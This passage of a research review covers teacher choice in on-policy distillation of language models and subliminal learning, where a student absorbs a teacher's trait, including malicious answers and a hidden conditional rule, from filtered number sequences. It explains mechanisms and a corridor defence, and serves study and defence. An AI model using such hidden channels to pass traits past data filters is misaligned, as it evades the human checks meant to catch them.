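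Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers give nearly the same probabilities on the student's text, even though they differ in size. Matching accuracy curves are indirect evidence, since students can reach the same score in different ways. Even if the inference is wrong, an engineer who chooses a teacher by its benchmark score can erase improvements the student already has.

### What happens during a successful run

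Li and colleagues compared two training runs of R1-Distill-1.5B, one that succeeded with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and one that failed with R1-Distill-7B. In the successful run, the overlap between the student's and teacher's tokens rose from about 72% (11 or 12 of 16) to 91% (14 or 15 of 16). The two models also became more alike in how evenly they spread their probability. Neither measure improved in the failed run.

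The shared tokens held 97–99% of both models' probability throughout training, so most of the learning must have come from redistributing probability among tokens that were already likely under both models. An ablation supports this, since training only on the shared tokens worked nearly as well as training on the student's whole list, and training only on tokens that appeared on only one list worked much worse.

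Two remedies helped teacher-student pairs that started badly. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses before on-policy distillation raised both the initial overlap and the final accuracy, but the comparison student skipped this step, so part of the benefit may come from the extra training. Using prompts that resemble those in the teacher's post-training also helped. Even rewording the instruction while keeping the same mathematics problems improved accuracy.

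Using the teacher's own training problems helped too, but it lowered the overlap ratio. The student put more probability on fewer shared tokens, so the ratio can fail to measure the kind of agreement that matters. Using the teacher's problems also made the student's responses less varied, so Li and colleagues recommend mixing in others. The benefit may not be general, since *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found no substantial difference from using the problems in two teachers' RL training.

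In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how overlap affects learning on science questions, tool use, biology and mathematics. High initial overlap did not predict a good result. Some teachers that started above 85% taught almost nothing because they were already nearly identical to the student. Ma and colleagues argue for a moderate starting overlap and report that the growth in overlap during training predicts the student's gain, at least on science and tool use.

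Their other results fit this less well. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the student's accuracy in mathematics rose from 16.4% to 86.4% while overlap grew by only 4.3 points. In biology, another teacher raised overlap by 30 points, but the student's accuracy fell from 32% to 28%, though that test had only 50 questions. Rising overlap is decent evidence that the student is adopting the teacher's habits, but it doesn't show whether the student benefits from them.

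### Whether the signal favours right answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, look at that matter directly. The rewards and penalties that the student gets for its tokens should improve accuracy if its right attempts come out better than its wrong ones. For a response y with n tokens, the average reward per token is

Δ(y) = (1/n) Σₜ [log p(yₜ) − log q(yₜ)]

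where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Wang and colleagues define the teacher's informativeness as

I = E[Δ(y) | y is right] − E[Δ(y) | y is wrong]

Δ is usually negative, because the student tends to give the tokens it wrote a higher probability than the teacher does. If Δ averages −0.2 on right attempts and −0.5 on wrong ones, then I is 0.3, and training discourages the wrong attempts more. If the two averages were swapped, training would discourage the right attempts more.

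Wang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-1.7B-Base from four teachers: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, and a version of each after RL. The two teachers without RL had an informativeness near zero, and their students improved quickly on easier problems but then stalled on harder ones. The 1.7B teacher with RL produced the best student, and its informativeness started below zero but later rose above it. The 4B teacher with RL was the most accurate of the four, but its informativeness stayed negative and it produced the worst student.

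It is unclear how much worse the larger teacher was. The training curves show its student stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but the table of final results gives 13.5% for the same models and method, compared with 13.7% for the student of the smaller RL teacher. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the student scored 28.1% with the larger teacher and 28.6% with the smaller one. When the student was Qwen3-1.7B, which had already had post-training, the larger teacher did better, but only by about one point on average across four benchmarks, by my calculation from the published scores.

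The two accounts agree that a teacher's test score is a poor guide and that researchers should examine the teacher on the student's own text, but they differ on what goes wrong. Li and colleagues calculated the same Δ for R1-Distill-1.5B's attempts under its good teacher, JustRL-1.5B, and its bad one, R1-Distill-7B. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt gets a higher Δ than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.73 for the good teacher and 0.75 for the bad one, so the bad teacher was slightly better at separating right attempts from wrong ones.

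Positive informativeness is therefore not sufficient. It isn't necessary at the start of training either, since Wang and colleagues' best teacher began below zero. Li and colleagues found that the failing teacher's signals were large at individual tokens but added up to a small gradient. They suggest, but have not tested, that signals at different positions partly cancelled out. The students were also very different, since R1-Distill-1.5B was already a reasoning model, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 4.5% on the seven benchmarks before distillation. Distillation may fail either because the teacher's signal is misleading or because it is unusable.

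*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) offers a definition that covers both. It calls a teacher reward-consistent if the update it causes is proportional to the one that RL would make to raise the student's expected reward. A sufficient form for such a teacher is

p(v) ∝ q(v) · exp(A(v)/β)

where A(v) is how much choosing token v raises the expected reward, and β is a positive constant. This teacher is a reweighted version of the student. It considers the same tokens, which keeps it compatible, and it shifts probability toward those that lead to right answers. A model can score far higher on benchmarks without looking anything like this on the student's text.

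Even a good teacher can give a misleading signal because Δ is an average over tokens. If a wrong solution has 100 tokens averaging −0.5, adding 400 filler tokens averaging zero raises its Δ to −0.1. Wang and colleagues saw students drift into padding their answers this way in some runs and stopping after a safe opening sentence in others. Capping extreme per-token values reduced the problem.

### Varying accuracy and alignment separately

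Replacing one teacher language model with another changes both the teacher's accuracy and its compatibility with the student. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) designed a much simpler task in which they could set accuracy and compatibility independently.

The teacher and the student each have the same items on a grid, for example 36 items on a 6 by 6 grid, where nearby items count as similar. The teacher has a label for every item and reveals one labelled example per class. A simulated student then gives every other item the label of the nearest example on its own grid. The researchers reduce representational alignment by shuffling the items so that the two grids differ, and they reduce the teacher's accuracy by corrupting its labels. A correct example can mislead a misaligned student, because an item from the middle of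 a class on the teacher's grid may lie among items of another class on the student's.

Sucholutsky and colleagues plot the student's accuracy against the teacher's accuracy and its alignment with the student, and call the result a utility curve. On average, a ten-point increase in alignment raised student accuracy by about two points. An aligned teacher that made many errors could therefore teach better than a misaligned expert.

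The researchers also had machine teachers choose examples for 480 people. An error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3 led to about the same accuracy as one with 40% of its labels wrong and an alignment of 0.8. However, the examples came from accurate teachers, and the researchers simulated the errors afterwards. The effect of alignment was also less clear when each class was a column of the grid, which people did not seem to expect.

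In further simulations, the teacher could take its students' grids into account. With one student, this amounts to perfect alignment. As the class grew, one set of examples had to serve students with different grids, so average accuracy fell quickly before levelling off. Larger classes were generally more diverse, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and diversity.

Sucholutsky and colleagues then used the curve to match 1,000 simulated students with up to 30 teachers. Average accuracy was 39%, compared with 38% when every student got the most accurate teacher and 32% with random matching. The best possible matching reached 49%, so using the curve achieved only a small part of the possible gain from choosing teachers individually. The simulated students kept the same grid throughout, whereas a distilled model's representations change as it learns, so training may be able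 to repair a language model's poor initial alignment.

### Token overlap is not representational alignment

The overlap ratio compares outputs, while representational alignment compares the relations between internal states. Either can be high without the other, so the overlap ratio should not be treated as the language-model version of alignment between grids.

Suppose a model's final matrix W multiplies a vector h to give the logits Wh. A second model with vectors Ah and final matrix WA⁻¹, where A stretches some directions more than others, has the same logits, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. The overlap is therefore 100% on every input, but the CKA between their vectors can be well below 1 because CKA changes under uneven stretching. Two models can also have the same h but different final matrices. Their CKA at that layer is then 1, but they may rank entirely different tokens highest.

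Real models are less extreme, and the two measures are probably correlated when one model is a lightly trained version of the other. Still, Li and colleagues' results concern overlap and don't establish that students need teachers with similar internal representations.

In *Compatibility Matters*, Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026) choose between two teachers at each token of the student's response. Their method can favour the teacher whose final-layer activations are closer to the student's, the one whose output probabilities are closer, or the one that is more confident. They consider comparing activations most natural when the models share an architecture, and otherwise they compare outputs.

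In a simplified model where only the student's last layer learns, a teacher's initial pull on the student is roughly ρ‖ω‖, where ρ measures how well the two models' features align and ‖ω‖ is the size of the teacher's output weights, which is related to its confidence. The teacher's accuracy does not appear in this formula. The number of training steps needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the pull, so halving the pull roughly quadruples the steps. This is consistent with the small gradients in Li and colleagues' failed run, but it doesn't prove that poor feature alignment caused them.

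In one experiment, the student had to solve a mathematics problem and write code for a graphics processor in the same response. Favouring the teacher whose outputs were closest to the student's gave a 29% success rate within 16 attempts, compared with 20% and 13% for the two teachers used separately. On the coding task alone, favouring the more confident teacher worked better, with 22% success in a single attempt compared with 14% when favouring the closer teacher. Wei and colleagues attribute the reversal to both teachers being poorly aligned with the student on the coding task. This can be only part of the explanation, because the same 8B coding model was a teacher in both tasks.

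### Which skills carry over to other tasks

A student may improve only on the training problems, or it may learn a way of working that also helps on other problems. Li, Kong and colleagues found that the outcome depends on whether the student and teacher come from the same base model. They call such pairs same-origin and all others cross-origin. In same-origin pairs, the teacher is often the student after RL.

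After distillation on English mathematics problems, students with same-origin teachers nearly matched their teachers on Chinese problems, chains of linked problems and coding. Students with cross-origin teachers improved mainly on the kind of problem they had trained on. One 7B student learned much less from a cross-origin 14B teacher than from a same-origin 7B teacher, although the 14B teacher was clearly more accurate. Overlap between student and teacher rose during training only in the same-origin pairs. In the main comparisons, the cross-origin teacher was also larger, so size may explain some of the difference.

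The students seem to have learned a way of reasoning more than particular solutions. Problems that the teacher failed in all four attempts were as useful for training as problems it always solved. The teacher's weaknesses also carried over. JustRL-1.5B was worse at science than its student, and distilling from it on mathematics problems alone lowered the student's science score.

Studies agree less about problems that the student cannot solve. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) restricted training to such problems and found that distillation failed to improve accuracy and often reduced it. This may be because the teacher has to continue from text that already contains an error. Li and colleagues found that their teacher helped less as the student's text got longer. Accuracy rose by 37 points when the teacher took over a long solution after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points when it took over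 after 16,000. Yet Li, Kong and colleagues also trained on problems that the student had failed in all four attempts, and the student scored at most 0.3 points lower than when trained on all problems.

Even when transfer is broad, on-policy distillation seems mainly to make the student's existing abilities more reliable, which would explain why a teacher so close to the student can be so effective. When Wang and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the undistilled student nearly caught up with the distilled ones. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), the gains came from problems the student could already solve in some of its attempts, and the student never did as well in one attempt after distillation as it had in many attempts before. The range of problems the student could solve at all grew somewhat more if it had first been fine-tuned on the teacher's text.

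A same-origin teacher's broad influence becomes a problem when engineers combine several teachers and assign each one a subject. Li, Kong and colleagues gave a 7B student a cross-origin 14B teacher for mathematics and a same-origin 7B teacher for science and instruction following. The 7B teacher was also very good at mathematics, and it influenced the student's mathematics even though it never scored a mathematics problem. As the researchers raised the share of mathematics problems, and so the 14B teacher's share of the scoring, the student's accuracy in mathematics fell.

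## How unrelated training data can carry a teacher's trait

In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait. For instance, a teacher that favours owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists starts naming the owl as its favourite animal.

### The number experiment

Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and several groups have since repeated it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher is an ordinary chat model whose system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, tells it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and discard every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student,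 a fresh copy of the same model without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, ran the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model named the cat 2.0% of the time before training, and the students averaged 67.7% over six runs. Another model had screened the numbers for hidden references to cats, such as 9 for nine lives or 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard computer code. The students were therefore probably not learning from a message that a person could decipher.

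More worrying traits can transfer in the same way. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher with a malicious system prompt, and the student's share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to about 30%. But the effect is not reliable. Preferences for some animals never transfer, and the strength of the effect depends on the LoRA rank and the prompt, as the next section discusses.

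A much simpler version uses a classifier of handwritten digits. In Kitkana and Arora (2026), *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, the network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that don't represent anything. The teacher learns to recognise digits through the first ten. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although its training included no digits or labels, the student classified 55% of test digits correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

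### Why the student moves toward the teacher

Shared starting weights are the key to the mathematical explanation. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training move it by D, to θ₀ + D. Let f(θ) be the list of all the outputs that the student will try to match, such as the three spare outputs on every noise image. If D is small, then

f(θ₀ + D) − f(θ₀) ≈ JD

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student minimises the squared error ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + D)‖². At θ₀ the gradient of this error is approximately −JᵀJD, so one step of gradient descent with a small learning rate η changes the student's weights by

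Δ = η JᵀJD

The inner product of this step with the teacher's own movement is

D·Δ = η DᵀJᵀJD = η‖JD‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher. The product is zero only if JD = 0, meaning the teacher's movement leaves the matched outputs unchanged to first order. The derivation does not depend on what the outputs mean, so it applies to numbers or noise as well as to text about cats.

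Suppose a model has two weights and its output is their sum, so J = (1, 1). If the teacher moves by D = (3, −1), its output rises by 2, and with η = 1 the student moves by (2, 2). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the inner product of the student's step with D is 6 − 2 = 4, so the step as a whole has a positive component along D. If the teacher had instead moved by (2, −2), its output would not have changed and the student would not have moved.

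If the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step, moving toward the teacher's weights also brings the student closer to the trait. In that case D = −ε∇L, where L is a loss that falls as the trait strengthens, and the student's step changes L by about −(η/ε)‖JD‖², which is negative or zero. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same result for the digit classifier in terms of its outputs. They also show that the guarantee weakens when the teacher trains for many steps, because the teacher's movement then includes the effects of other training examples and J changes along the way, so the squared term is only part of the total.

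### What the argument leaves open

A positive inner product can be very small, and the trait may depend on parts of D that the matched outputs barely reflect. Zhang and Chen (*Quantum Subliminal Learning*, 2026) tested this with networks that classify both digits and clothing. They trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. A narrow conventional network passed on about 41% of the confusion, a small convolutional network almost none, and a simulated quantum network 95%. The inner-product result applies to all three networks, so it cannot explain why the amounts differ.

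Zhang and Chen attribute the difference to how much of the relevant movement is visible in the public outputs. Their estimate of the visible share ranked the networks correctly but predicted the amount poorly, giving 0.11 for the network that passed on 41%. In their version with spare outputs, students improved as the teacher moved further from the start, then got worse once it had moved so far that J at the starting point no longer described the outputs well.

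One good step also doesn't guarantee that later steps will be good. At every step of the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the spare outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The two pointed in compatible directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they removed the shared component, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before. A tiny bias over many steps can therefore be enough to teach the student to classify digits. The intervention may exaggerate the component's importance, however, because it removed the component only when it helped with digits and left it in place when it hurt.

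The argument does not cover models with different starting weights. For such models, the gap between the teacher's and student's outputs includes both JD and the difference between their starting points, and the student's gradient need not have any relation to D. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation in terms of the data. A student can recover the teacher's bias from a shift in the numbers only if it has the same internal structures that turned the bias into that shift.

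### The vector that the student learns

Blank and colleagues looked for what a language model changes in its activations when it learns a trait this way. Their answer is a steering vector, a direction in the residual stream that shifts the model's behaviour toward the trait when added to its activations. They call the original model, before any prompting or training, the reference model. If h is the residual-stream vector at the marker that opens the model's reply, the two vectors they compare are

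v_teacher = average of [h_reference(cat prompt, x) − h_reference(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_reference(neutral prompt, x)]

where the averages run over the number prompts x. The first vector measures what the cat prompt does to the model, and the second what the fine-tuning does to it. They come out closely aligned. Over the first 1,000 training steps the cosine between them rose steadily, while for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher it stayed around 0.1. Some of the alignment could come from features common to all such students, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the part that the vectors shared across traits. Matching teachers and students remained similar, and mismatched pairs were typically near zero.

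Similar directions could still be a by-product of training, so they intervened on each vector in turn:

| Vector | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Add it to the reference model, with no training | The trait appears much more often |
| Student | Reset the trained student to the reference model's value along it | Over half of the trait's expression disappears |
| Teacher | Add it to the reference model in place of the cat prompt, and train a student on the resulting numbers | The student acquires the trait |
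| Teacher | Remove it from the prompted teacher while it writes the numbers | The student acquires almost none of the trait |

The results were similar when the teacher had acquired its preference for cats through fine-tuning instead of a prompt, although its student's preference was weaker to begin with, at 19.2% of answers naming the cat. Adding the student's vector to the reference model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%.

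These tests are strong evidence that one direction accounts for much of the effect, but not all of it. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that for Qwen, neither adding nor removing the student's vector fully accounts for the preference. They also chose the layer and strength separately for each test, which gave them some freedom to find settings that worked.

Blank and colleagues suggest that numbers can carry a teacher's love of cats because adding a vector to a model has two effects. It makes the model talk about cats, and it slightly changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens, including numbers, in ways specific to that model. The filter removes references to cats from the data but leaves the second effect. The student can imitate that effect by learning the vector, which also gives it the love of cats. In support of this, adding half of v_teacher to the reference model made the teacher's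 numbers easier to predict, closing about 32% of the gap between having no cat prompt and having one.

If this is right, a student should learn any vector added to its teacher, even a meaningless one. Blank and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by models steered with random vectors, and the students did learn the vectors. The students' behaviour changed noticeably only when the vector already had a clear meaning, such as talking like a pirate. Blank and colleagues call the general process steering vector distillation and regard subliminal learning as a special case.

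### Predicting which traits transfer, and to whom

The vector account predicts that if steering the reference model with the teacher's vector cannot make it favour an animal, a student that learns the vector will not favour that animal either. Researchers can test the steering before they train a student. Blank and colleagues measured both effects for 16 animals in Qwen and found a correlation of 0.752. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training produced the preference. For the peacock, steering worked well but training for two passes through the data did not. After ten passes, the student's preference was about as strong as under steering. With only 16 animals the exact correlation is uncertain, but the pattern also held in a Llama and an OLMo model.

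The account also explains why the trait usually fails to pass between different models. Two models encode the same concept along different directions, so a cat vector's side effects on numbers should also differ between them. To test this, Blank and colleagues extracted vectors for ten traits in Qwen and OLMo, then steered each model with its own vector while it read text written by itself or by the other model. Steering reliably helped a model predict its own trait-influenced text, but it made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

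Training gave the same result. OLMo students did not learn to favour cats, dogs or tigers from Qwen's numbers to any meaningful extent, and Qwen students did not learn it from OLMo's. Belonging to the same family was not enough either. These are the rates at which Qwen2.5 models of different sizes named the cat after training on the 7B model's numbers:

| Student size | Before training | After training |
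|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7B, the teacher's own model | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

### Why the optimiser matters

Blank and colleagues found that their students acquired the cat preference with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, but not with plain gradient descent. This held even when they adjusted the learning rates so that both reached a similar training loss. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, which makes the steps more equal in size.

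The gradients on the cat teacher's numbers contain a small, consistent push along v_teacher. Under plain gradient descent, a small fraction of the LoRA weights have gradients so large that they overwhelm this push. When Blank and colleagues froze the tenth of the weights that Adam would have scaled down the most, and used one common scale for the rest, the student acquired the preference again. Adam therefore seems to help mainly by limiting the updates to a few weights with very large gradients. The result is not settled, because Nief and colleagues got transfer with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, though Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this.

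This is awkward for the linearised argument, which assumes plain gradient descent, not Adam. In the two-weight example, the student's step was (2, 2) and the teacher's movement was (3, −1). If an optimiser made the second weight's step ten times larger, the student would move by (2, 20), and the inner product would be 6 − 20 = −14. The argument explains why the numbers contain a signal, but whether the student learns it depends on how the optimiser updates each weight.

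The vector account is also incomplete, because it does not explain the digit classifier, where plain gradient descent can transfer the trait. When Blank and colleagues trained only the network's biases, which amounts to adding a fixed vector at each layer, the student's accuracy stayed close to chance.

### Explanations in terms of tokens

Two earlier explanations focus on particular tokens in the data. One, proposed by Zur and colleagues, is that some tokens are entangled, so that making one more likely also makes another more likely. A model scores every token in its vocabulary from a single vector with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, so the directions for unrelated tokens have to overlap. In an example from Nief and colleagues, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A teacher that favors owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learns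 to write "087" would become more likely to say "owl".

Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still passed to the student when they removed entangled tokens from the training data. They pointed instead to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. For example, given the same sequence, an owl-loving teacher might continue with a 4 and a cat-loving one with a 7. Training on these positions alone preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened or eliminated it.

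Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared token measures with vector measures on the same students. They trained a student on data from each of 30 teachers, one per trait, and recorded how much the log-probability of all 30 traits changed. For example, an emerald-loving teacher could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. They tested how well the measures matched the resulting 30 by 30 table in twelve settings with Qwen2.5. Two measures based on entangled tokens did poorly, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44. A vector measure, which added the teacher's prompt vector to the untrained student and recorded which traits became more likely, had correlations between 0.35 and 0.81.

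A third token measure, which scores how similarly two traits shift the probabilities of the numbers, reached 0.28 to 0.72. So the data's token statistics are informative, even though the supposed pairs of entangled tokens explain little. Some entanglement probably exists. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that it had a causal effect in a number-sequence experiment, but not the dominant one. Entanglement is also easy to mismeasure, because some models split a number into several tokens. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026), an apparent reversal of the association in Qwen disappeared when the comparison was limited to numbers of the same length.

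Another objection to entanglement, from Blank and colleagues, is that the student never names the cat when asked for its least favourite animal. If training had merely made the word "cat" more likely, the word should appear there too. Divergence tokens, however, are compatible with the vector account, because they identify where in the data the signal is, while the vector describes what the student learns from it.

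### How the signal builds up

Liu and colleagues connect the two by measuring how strongly each number sequence reflects the trait. For a response r to a prompt p, they define the preference gap as

G(p, r) = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p)

where the average runs over several neutral system prompts. If a model gives a sequence a probability of 0.02 with the owl prompt and 0.01 with every neutral one, the gap is log 2, or about 0.69. Single sequences can have negative gaps. But averaged over what the teacher writes, the gap equals an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences between the teacher's distribution with the trait prompt and its neutral ones, so it is never negative.

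A few tokens account for most of the gap. The five with the largest contributions, positive or negative, made up on average 71% of the total absolute contribution in the malicious teacher's sequences and 67% in the owl teacher's. The sequences are typically just under 40 tokens long, so an even spread would give five tokens about 13%. This concentration fits Schrodi and colleagues' finding that divergence tokens are few but important. On its own, the concentration is weaker evidence, because the five largest contributions will exceed an even share in any sequence.

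Liu and colleagues measured how far training moves the student along a trait direction, which they define as the difference between the model's representation of the trait prompt and its average representation of the neutral prompts. The gap of a single sequence barely predicted the effect of one training step on that sequence, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement along the trait direction was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging over a group removes a lot of noise, which would raise the correlation in any case, and there was only one student per group. Still, the result agrees with Kitkana and Arora's account of a weak push that accumulates.

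The gap also affects behaviour. Liu and colleagues sorted numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher by how owl-like they were, and trained six students on different portions. The two students trained on the most owl-like numbers named the owl about 16% of the time, and the other four less than 1%. Choosing the data can therefore give a student a preference that nobody gave the teacher. In another experiment, they replaced part of an owl-loving teacher's data after each pass. The student named the owl 1.7% of the time when the replacements were chosen at random, and 96% of the time when they were the ones with the highest gap, measured on the student at that point.

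A high gap at the start is not enough, however. Liu and colleagues let Qwen, Llama and Gemma students each select the most owl-like sequences from the other models' output. In five of six pairings, these sequences had a higher average gap than those the student selected from its own model's output, yet the preference transferred much less. In a separate diagnostic run, these students' weights moved about as far as they did with data from their own model, but mostly stopped moving in the owl direction. Differences between models seem to matter throughout training, not only when the student first reads the data.

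### Holding the student in a corridor

Liu and colleagues use the trait direction to limit what the student acquires. Before training, they write a set of questions with fixed answers, some of which express the trait and some of which do not. They measure how the trait prompt changes the log-probabilities of these answers, and combine the changes into a single score. Let c be how far the student's score has moved since the start of training. The loss becomes

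L = L_ordinary + λ[max(0, c − τ)² + max(0, −τ − c)²]

Between −τ and τ, the corridor, the added penalty is zero and the student trains normally. Outside it, the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The width depends on how much the score varies across questions in the untrained model, and the training program checks it every five steps. These are the results for Qwen, as the percentage of answers that express the trait:

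| Trait | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 |
| Cat | 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 |
| Tiger | 7.9 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.3 |
| Malicious answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 6.4 |

The results of ordinary fine-tuning varied a lot between runs, so the exact size of each reduction is uncertain. Accuracy on the number task fell by no more than 0.14 percentage points. In Llama, the corridor cut the owl preference from 17.8% to 0.6% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The other traits had hardly transferred to Llama even without the corridor.

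A more common safeguard is to penalise any departure from the original model's output probabilities. A penalty strong enough to push malicious answers below the corridor's 6.4% lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Kitkana and Arora tested a penalty on the digit classifier that was strongest at the start and then faded out. It slowed the student's learning, but final accuracy on digits was still 49%, compared with 55% without the penalty.

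It is less clear whether the corridor works by blocking the trait direction specifically. When Liu and colleagues constrained a random direction perpendicular to the owl direction, the owl preference was 13.0%, compared with 15.4% for ordinary fine-tuning in that set of runs. But when they built the score from the same questions with the animal labels shuffled, the preference fell to 2.6%, almost as low as the 2.0% with the correct labels, even though the student still drifted noticeably along the owl direction. Holding the student's answers about animals in place may be enough to suppress the preference, whether or not the score captures the trait itself. Another limit is that, for the malicious trait, 6.4% of answers were still misaligned even though the measured drift was almost exactly zero.

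The method also requires someone to know which trait to look for. One corridor can cover two traits, and when the teacher was both owl-loving and malicious, a single corridor reduced the owl preference from 21% to 2% and misaligned answers from 43% to zero. But the developers had to name both traits and write questions for each before training began.

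## When hidden traits pass, fade or stay unexpressed

Whether a student picks up a trait from its teacher's numbers depends heavily on how engineers train and test it. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and found that the teacher's animal preference usually passed most strongly at a middle rank. Students named the cat in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. The best rank varied by animal and was 32 for the wolf. When they trained all the weights instead, the preference did not pass. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

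### The same words in training and testing

Nief and colleagues also varied the system prompt. Qwen's default one tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Another version told it that it was ChatGPT, created by OpenAI, and a third was empty. These are the percentages of answers that named the wolf, for students at rank 32:

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
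|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The 12.9% in the first row may just be how often Qwen picks the wolf when it has no system prompt, since students trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored 13.0% in the same test. It is probably not a weaker form of the learned preference. Using the same prompt in training and testing doesn't guarantee transfer. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, students of an owl-loving teacher named the owl only 1.0% of the time.

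To see where the preference was stored, the researchers switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens during testing. Leaving it on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and leaving it on everywhere except that word eliminated the effect. The student seems to have tied the preference to words that appeared in every training example. When the system prompt was empty, the student tied the preference to the chat format's markers, which are in every conversation.

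### An artifact of LoRA or a general mechanism

The learning rate is a simpler explanation for the disagreement about rank. Nief and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002 for every rank, but with their settings low ranks need a much larger one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reproduced the curve in which transfer peaks at middle ranks. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

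The failure of full fine-tuning depended on the amount of data. With 500,000 different sequences, the preference passed strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating a small dataset did not make up for having fewer different sequences. After 40 passes through 10,000 sequences, high-rank students still showed a weaker preference than they did after two passes through 25,800.

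Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with a lot of freedom can fit a small dataset by memorising it. A student with less freedom has to find a simple change that accounts for all the sequences, and adopting the teacher's preference for cats is such a change. Extra data makes memorising harder for any student. If this is right, other ways of restricting the student should have the same effect as a low rank. At rank 128 and with 10,000 sequences, the student never named the cat, but it did so about 80% of the time when the researchers added a penalty that kept the weight changes small.

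Blank and colleagues also found that the trait passed only under low-rank training, but they saw this as a clue to a general process in which the student learns the teacher's steering vector. They found that the student also learns this vector under full fine-tuning, though more weakly and less consistently. The newer results favour their explanation over the claim that the effect is an artifact. In Feng and colleagues' penalised rank-128 student, a single direction in each weight matrix was enough to reproduce nearly all of the preference, much as a steering vector would.

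The results do not support every part of the vector account. Blank and colleagues found that steering could not make Qwen favour frogs or rabbits, and that neither preference passed to students. Feng and colleagues got both preferences to transfer strongly at rank 1 with a higher learning rate, although they ran only one student for each. So a trait that fails a steering test may still transfer. Feng and colleagues also got transfer with plain gradient descent, using 100,000 different sequences and a very large learning rate, so transfer doesn't require Adam, though Adam makes it easier.

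More complex traits follow the pattern less closely. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters after training on ordinary answers from a copy of itself that had learned to count them. Feng and colleagues repeated this with a smaller model, and full fine-tuning gave about half the improvement that LoRA did. They also tested a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. The rule passed best at LoRA ranks 3 to 8 and never under full fine-tuning. A trait may need a certain number of directions, which too low a rank cannot provide, but this is a guess because each trait was tested with only one teacher.

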